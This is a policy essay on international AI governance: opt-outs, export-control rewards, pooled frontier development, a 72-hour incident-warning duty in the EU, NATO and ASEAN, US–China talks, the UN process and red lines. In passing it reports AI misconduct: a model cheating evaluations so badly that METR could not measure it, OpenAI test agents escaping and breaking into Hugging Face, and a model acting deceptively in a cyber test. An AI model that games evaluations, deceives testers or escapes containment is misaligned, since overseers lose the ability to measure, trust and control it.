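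Testing is also difficult because a model may perform below its ability, which Harack and colleagues list as an open problem. In June 2026 the evaluator METR reported that one OpenAI model cheated so much that METR could not reliably measure its abilities, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note in *Access is Not Safety*.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but would be able to after five years of serious effort. They expected rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify even then. Both forecasts assume that governments fund the work. Meanwhile, algorithms that need less computation will make small sites more dangerous.

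### Opt-outs

The EU's opt-out for GM crops worked because the effects of growing them stay mostly within the country. Some uses of AI are similar, since a government can keep a model out of its schools or police stations without affecting its neighbours.

Opt-outs would not work for the development of frontier models, because those who opt out can still be harmed by them. Hugging Face, for example, could not have protected itself from OpenAI's escaped test models by opting out of the technology.

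Suppose ten states each host one developer, and each developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster that reaches everyone. A safety rule would cut that chance to 0.1%. These figures are invented to illustrate how an opt-out affects the other states.

| Situation | Chance of a disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| All ten developers follow the rule | 1.0% |
| One state opts out | 1.9% |
| One state opts out and four more developers move there | 5.4% |
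| No developer follows the rule | 9.6% |

One opt-out nearly doubles the danger to all ten states, though they are still much safer than they would be with no rule. The greater threat is that developers will move to avoid the rule. A company can train its next model in another country, whereas a maize field in Austria can't be moved to Spain to escape Austrian law.

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, and they argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They would allow no exceptions because they think superintelligence built with present methods would probably be disastrous. A government that thinks the danger is smaller could reasonably accept some opt-outs to get an agreement at all.

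Letting a state adopt a rule late does less harm than exempting it from the rule. A state with no frontier developer could start reporting or testing two years after the others with almost no added risk, as long as developers could not move there in the meantime.

### Rewards for equivalent controls

The United States rewards countries that match its export controls on quantum computers by waiving the licence requirement for exports to them. This method needs a state that has something others want, publishes its conditions and honours them.

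The United States has a great deal to offer other countries because it controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, against 15% for China and 5% for the EU, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It could promise access to its best models or chips to any country that required independent testing and incident reports. But it would be rewarding other countries for rules that it does not impose on its own companies.

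The promise would also be hard to believe after the American order of June 2026, though published conditions and a notice period would help. Even with these, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey object that access would not make a model any safer, and they want a say in how developers train and test models, which customers do not get. Europe badly wanted Mythos 5, for example, and in July it behaved deceptively in a British cyber test.

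Suppliers also have worries, because a model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Harack and colleagues consider later misuse the main limit on agreements to share chips or knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest that exporters could replace bans on whole countries with narrower controls if they could verify how customers use their chips. A government could then get chips by accepting oversight, a strong incentive for states that the United States now refuses to supply. But buyers might suspect that the monitoring equipment was there to spy on them or switch off their chips.

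### Pooled development

Middle-sized powers could create a reward of their own by building a frontier model together and giving access to every member that accepts its safety rules. Abecassis and colleagues base their argument on the fixed cost of training, which is the same whether the model serves one country or twenty, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost more than $20 billion. They propose a few central sites, shared funding and licences for members, drawing on precedents such as Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN.

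States that pool resources to build a frontier model can write safety rules into the founding agreement and withhold the model from any state that refuses them. Members could also check on one another without new technology. Harack and colleagues rate pooling as verifiable today, because a joint institution normally shows its members how it uses their contributions.

The main objections concern money and chips. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, who favours more European computing capacity, said that Europe currently has neither the appetite nor the investment for the frontier race. In her London speech *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, she pointed out that Meta will spend around $125 billion on chips this year and is still struggling to catch up. That is about six times the $20 billion cost of the 2028 cluster in the pooling proposal. Meta buys chips for many purposes, but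 the comparison suggests that $20 billion would not be enough to stay competitive.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who support pooling, accept that Europe has only about a tenth as much computing capacity in operation as the United States. New techniques let data centres in several countries train one model together, but nobody has yet shown that the most attractive of them work at the scale of the largest models. The partners would also need American chips, so the US government could still hold them back.

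A partnership would add another frontier developer to the race, and its members would not necessarily care more about safety than existing developers do, since they might be just as worried about falling behind. The argument that a partnership would improve safety therefore depends on binding its members to safety commitments before they have a model of their own to protect.

Valtonen proposes pooling the testing instead, through a network of companies, safety institutes, security authorities and researchers who would evaluate models, find weaknesses and share early warnings. This would cost far less, and states could begin without waiting for universal agreement. The reward for joining would be weaker, though, because members would learn about other countries' models but not get one of their own.

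### Parallel rules around a veto

The other Wassenaar members could work around Russia's veto because Russia supplied little of the equipment in question. Frontier AI does not meet this condition, because the US and Chinese governments are the most likely to block a rule on development. If every other country adopted the same rule, it would cover very little frontier training.

Other states can still influence American companies through things they control. The EU uses access to its market, though this works less well for models that a company hasn't released. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory make safety rules a condition of supplying chips and chipmaking machines, but they depend on the United States for security or components.

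### A 72-hour warning in three blocs

Suppose governments consider committing to notify partners of a serious AI incident within, say, 72 hours. An AI agent escapes from a company's test on Monday and enters computers in another country. The company tells its own government at noon on Tuesday, so the government has until noon on Friday to warn its partners. The 72 hours have to start when the government learns of the incident, or a slow company could put its government in breach.

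Each bloc would need a different text. These are illustrations, not official drafts.

| Bloc | Likely objectors | Wording that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Governments protecting AI companies or military secrets | Member states must notify the Commission and one another within 72 hours, except about military systems |
| NATO | The United States | Allies will warn any ally whose networks are at risk within 72 hours, through existing channels |
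| ASEAN | Members with few cyber staff, or with scam centres on their territory | Members will endeavour to notify affected members within 72 hours; a notice implies no responsibility |

In the EU, the Commission could propose the duty as an amendment to the AI Act, which already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Parliament and a qualified majority of governments would have to agree. France, Germany and Italy might object to the burden on their companies, as they did in 2023, but they would again need a fourth government to block it. Limiting the first notice to what happened and how to guard against it, with the cause to follow later, would meet much of their concern. Companies in Europe already know the 72-hour deadline from data protection law, which applies it to reporting breaches. If ministers used a foreign policy decision instead, any one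 government could veto it.

At NATO the International Staff would draft the text, and the chair could put it under the silence procedure. The United States would be the most likely to break silence, since most of the warnings would concern American companies. But it has already agreed to exchange alerts with China, so it can hardly object in principle to warning its allies. It would probably insist that NATO get no power to investigate and that each ally decide what to disclose, as allies do when they lend cyber capabilities. The others could offer something in return, such as equally quick warnings of attacks on American companies' data centres in Europe. If Washington still refused, the remaining allies could warn one another, but they would miss incidents at the American companies, which matter most.

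ASEAN's digital ministers would probably take up the proposal, perhaps in 2027 under Singapore's chairmanship. A government without a round-the-clock cyber team could not promise to meet the deadline, but Singapore, Japan or Australia could pay for staff and training, and the regional emergency response team could supply a standard form. Cambodia or Myanmar might fear that a notice about criminals using AI on their territory would amount to a confession, and either could block the text. ASEAN's checklist for the cyber norms offers a solution, because under it a government can acknowledge a message without accepting the claim. The ministers could let a few members start first under ASEAN Minus X only if they put the duty into a digital trade agreement and all eleven members consented.

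Even if all three texts passed, each bloc's members would owe these duties only to one another. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in California and shut down a hospital in Bangkok, the United States would have to warn any NATO ally at risk, but not Thailand.

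## Who should agree first: a small group, the United States and China, or everyone?

An early-warning rule among NATO allies would leave out Thailand, while a rule for every country could take years to negotiate. Some people therefore want willing states to go first and let the rest join later. Others think little will change until the United States and China agree, because their companies build nearly all the leading models. Supporters of the UN want every country to take part from the start. The American government rejects global governance of AI.

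Governments are trying all of these routes at once. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The Center suggests that the small coalitions and the US–China deal on incident alerts might eventually come together in the UN's processes.

### Willing states first

Governments that start without the leading powers hope to set rules that outsiders will later have to meet. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, makes this argument in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He wants every country to act immediately, without waiting for a treaty. Each would license AI companies, make them liable for harm and halt the most dangerous work, above all recursive self-improvement,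 in which AI builds better AI. Countries would also close their markets to any company that could not meet basic safety requirements.

American companies depend on foreign users. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that America's leading AI platforms have a billion users, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. He cited this as proof of American success, but it also indicates what the companies could lose if other countries closed their markets. The loss would be smaller than the figure suggests, because many of those users pay nothing.

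A country that bans a model also hurts itself, because it loses access to the model. Europeans spent months in 2026 trying to get access to Claude Mythos, so they would be reluctant to ban its successor. The United States can retaliate too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American technology companies. And a ban on sales does little about a model that escapes during testing, before it goes on sale.

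France's president, Emmanuel Macron, offered an answer to the first of these problems at the General Assembly. He proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model, so that nobody becomes a vassal of the great powers, according to 정's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026). Countries with their own model could more easily refuse an unsafe American one. But anyone can copy an open model and remove its safeguards, so the plan is hard to reconcile with demands to keep frontier AI under control.

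The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is an encouraging precedent for agreement among willing states. In October 1996, after talks that worked by consensus had failed to produce a ban, Canada invited governments that wanted one to negotiate separately. By December 1997, 122 governments had signed. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, yet the legal trade in mines almost stopped. But the treaty did not stop Russia from laying mines across Ukraine, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since withdrawn, citing the Russian threat. Its members could also give up mines without needing anything from the countries that stayed out, whereas most countries that want rules on frontier AI want to buy it from American companies.

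### Washington and Beijing first

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead the search for global guardrails but "needs the US and China on board". A stronger view is that only these two countries matter at first.

The case for starting with the United States and China is that their governments supervise nearly all the companies that could train a frontier model. Each is reluctant to accept limits mainly because the other might not. An agreement between them would weaken that objection in a way that no agreement among other countries could. Even the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has pointed out that Cold War rivals accepted the need to manage a danger they shared.

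The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons began with the United States and the Soviet Union, which submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in August 1967. They opened the treaty to other countries less than a year later, and nearly every state eventually joined. India refused, objecting that five countries could keep weapons that everyone else had to renounce. An AI agreement drafted by the United States and China could draw the same complaint if it let them keep the most capable models and barred others from building them. A two-country draft would also embarrass China, which wants the UN to be the main channel.

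The United States and China would need little trust to use each other's alerts about escaped AI agents, because the government that receives an alert can check it by searching its own networks. A lack of alerts is harder to interpret. Victims disclose some incidents, as Australia did in September, but an escape that harms nobody abroad could stay secret, so each side would have to guess whether the other had nothing to report.

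Limits on AI training would have to be verified. Under the 1972 arms agreements, the Americans and Soviets used satellites to count each other's missile launchers rather than relying on declarations. Satellites cannot show what the chips in a data centre are computing, so for now each country would have to admit the other's inspectors.

The United States and China have accepted one limit on AI without any means of checking it. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They were probably able to agree because neither gave up anything it wanted.

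Wider relations between the United States and China have been getting worse (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The alert system shows that the two countries can still make a narrow deal, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept limits on what their companies build.

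### Everyone, through the United Nations

Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told UN News (2026) that "not one country can actually deal with this technology on its own". *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (The Elders, 2026), published in March by a group of former presidents, scientists and Nobel laureates, calls AI a shared challenge, "not a race between a handful of countries or companies", and gives the UN an essential role. In July, Guterres warned that governments and citizens would lose influence over the technology if it kept developing without common rules (United Nations, 2026).

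These arguments about fairness also have a practical side. A company that dislikes the rules at home could train its next model in a country that had no part in writing them. That country would have little reason to enforce them and might welcome the investment. Whether a rule lasts therefore depends partly on states that have no frontier developer today.

Developing countries' support may cost money. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asks governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress. At a summit in Barbados in November, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Rich countries could offer such help in return for agreement to safety rules, much as the strict states in the five-state example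 paid the reluctant ones.

The General Assembly created two bodies for this work in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews the research and has 40 experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with what AI can do, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, described the report as a common baseline that any government could use, according to Mila, Bengio's research institute. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling".

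Governments discuss the findings in the other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The meeting resulted in a summary by its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, which does not commit any government to anything. It recorded broad themes, such as narrowing the AI gap between rich and poor countries and protecting human rights and children.

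Guterres wants the two bodies to produce more. On 23 November, at the Barbados summit, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, and that companies must also be accountable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

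| Date | Step in the UN process |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governments promise a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly creates both |
| July 2026 | The panel publishes its preliminary report and the Dialogue meets for the first time |
| May 2027 | The Dialogue meets again, in New York, with the panel's next report |
| November 2027 | Guterres's deadline for a framework |

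Governments took 22 months to get from the promise to the first meeting. If the computation used to train leading models doubles about every six months, it grew about thirteenfold in that time, and by November 2027 it will have grown about eightyfold since the promise. Binding rules could take much longer. Governments began formal expert talks on autonomous weapons at the UN in 2017, and in November 2026 Guterres was still asking them to start negotiating a treaty.

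The number of countries is only part of the reason for the delay, because governments take years to put rules with penalties in place, however many of them are involved. The EU has 27 members and majority voting, and it took more than five years to get from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act to the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Støre and Stubb published their Call for Control within days, but it bound nobody. The General Assembly could also adopt a non-binding framework quickly, and by majority vote if the United States objected.

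### Why Washington refuses

In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He refused to hold back a technology that he said would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Justice Department would watch AI closely and existing law would deal with any problems. The title of Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026) indicates that he also compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change.

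Kratsios had given fuller reasons in New Delhi that February. He feared that countries would treat AI as they had treated nuclear power, a source of abundance they had "abandoned and left unrealized". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition, keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and gives officials an excuse to centralise control, which makes tyranny more likely. He said that governance "must be local" because each country has its own needs, and that international efforts tend to be "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

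The point about established companies is partly right. Large developers can afford testing and paperwork that would strain a small one, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are among those asking for common standards. A threshold that exempts small developers, as the EU's does, partly addresses this concern. The claim about developing countries is weaker, since many of them are asking for more cooperation through the UN. The nuclear comparison supports both sides. Fear did slow nuclear power, but countries have also traded reactors and fuel for decades under inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, a global body that grew out of an American proposal.

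The American refusal is narrower than it sounds. The United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the Delhi Declaration at the end of the same summit, according to Brookings. In September 2025 it had told the UN that it preferred to work with like-minded nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. It has since agreed with China on alerts and with eight partners on supply chains. American officials object most to an international body with authority over AI. An agreement that each government enforced at home, like the export control lists, would avoid that objection, but negotiators would still have to overcome the officials' view that safety rules slow down American companies.

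### Britain's plan for the G20

The G20's members are 19 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU and the African Union. It is small enough for leaders to negotiate in one room. Britain takes over the presidency from the United States in December 2026. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the centre of the programme and work towards common principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). He presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

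On 30 November he outlined a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the leaders will approve at their summit in November 2027. It would ask for four guardrails, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026):

- people can intervene when AI goes wrong
- developers disclose risks and report incidents
- independent bodies check that models are safe
- safeguards prevent misuse

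Britain's AI Security Institute is preparing technical standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The British government has offered to share the institute's expertise with other countries and to help companies with independent evaluations. Like Singapore's cyber training in ASEAN, the offer would give governments that cannot test models themselves a practical benefit from joining. The government plans to publish its full priorities after Miami, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

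Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which reports an analysis by Politico. Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, brought its governments together behind stricter financial regulation. They agreed because the crisis had made the existing rules, the fallback in the terms of the five-state example, look disastrous to everyone, including the United States, which had just rescued its own banks. The Trump administration does not see the lack of a global AI agreement as a disaster, and the G20 works by consensus. The article also lists Chinese ambitions, disputes inside the British cabinet and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

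Britain is also giving up a source of influence by waiting to legislate. Burnham wants international principles to come before any dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September. A government that already enforced the four guardrails could show that they work and make access to its market depend on them, though waiting may make Britain more acceptable to Washington as a broker. Burnham accepts that governments may need to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

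### Name the red lines now, or negotiate them?

Whoever agrees first also needs something specific to agree on. One option is a set of red lines, which are prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The French safety group CeSIA and The Future Society, a think tank, led the effort. The signatories included more than 300 prominent people, 15 of them winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, and more than 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

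The call names no red lines. The organisers list examples separately, such as AI control over nuclear launches, and say the campaign does not endorse any particular one. Scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions. Leaving the lines unspecified made it easier for people with different priorities, in rival countries, to sign the same text. It also avoided a harmful wording that supporters might later have had to defend. Fearon's model suggests another advantage, since choosing among several possible lines early can start a long fight over which to adopt.

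Critics object that without the lines the call is hard to distinguish from a general demand for regulation, and that signatories may later discover they wanted different things. They also argue that most of the examples lack a clear trigger. One example is a ban on AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. A chatbot that teaches microbiology helps a little, so governments would need a test to enforce the ban, such as whether beginners using the model get further with a laboratory task than beginners using a search engine. They would then have to decide how large a difference would violate the ban.

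Defenders of the call reply that such a number can be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful. Regulators set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophic failure for aircraft and nuclear plants, and a figure twice as high might have served nearly as well. A technical body could choose the thresholds for AI and update them as the science improved. That would be a reasonable division of labour if diplomats created the body, but putting off definitions has often failed. Leaders at the 2025 Paris summit adopted none of the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. ASEAN, by contrast, accepted eleven cyber norms within months because someone else had already written them.

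With less than four weeks left, governments are almost certain to miss the target. The Paris Call set no common risk limits. The EU's AI Act comes closest to what the organisers wanted because it bans some uses, such as social scoring, and backs the bans with fines. However, it applies only in the EU's market.

Some campaigners, including Aguirre, want governments to ban recursive self-improvement now rather than wait for negotiators. Burnham also names it as a central concern, but his compact would require only that people can intervene. Companies already use AI to help build their next models, so a ban would have to specify how much of that work people must still do.
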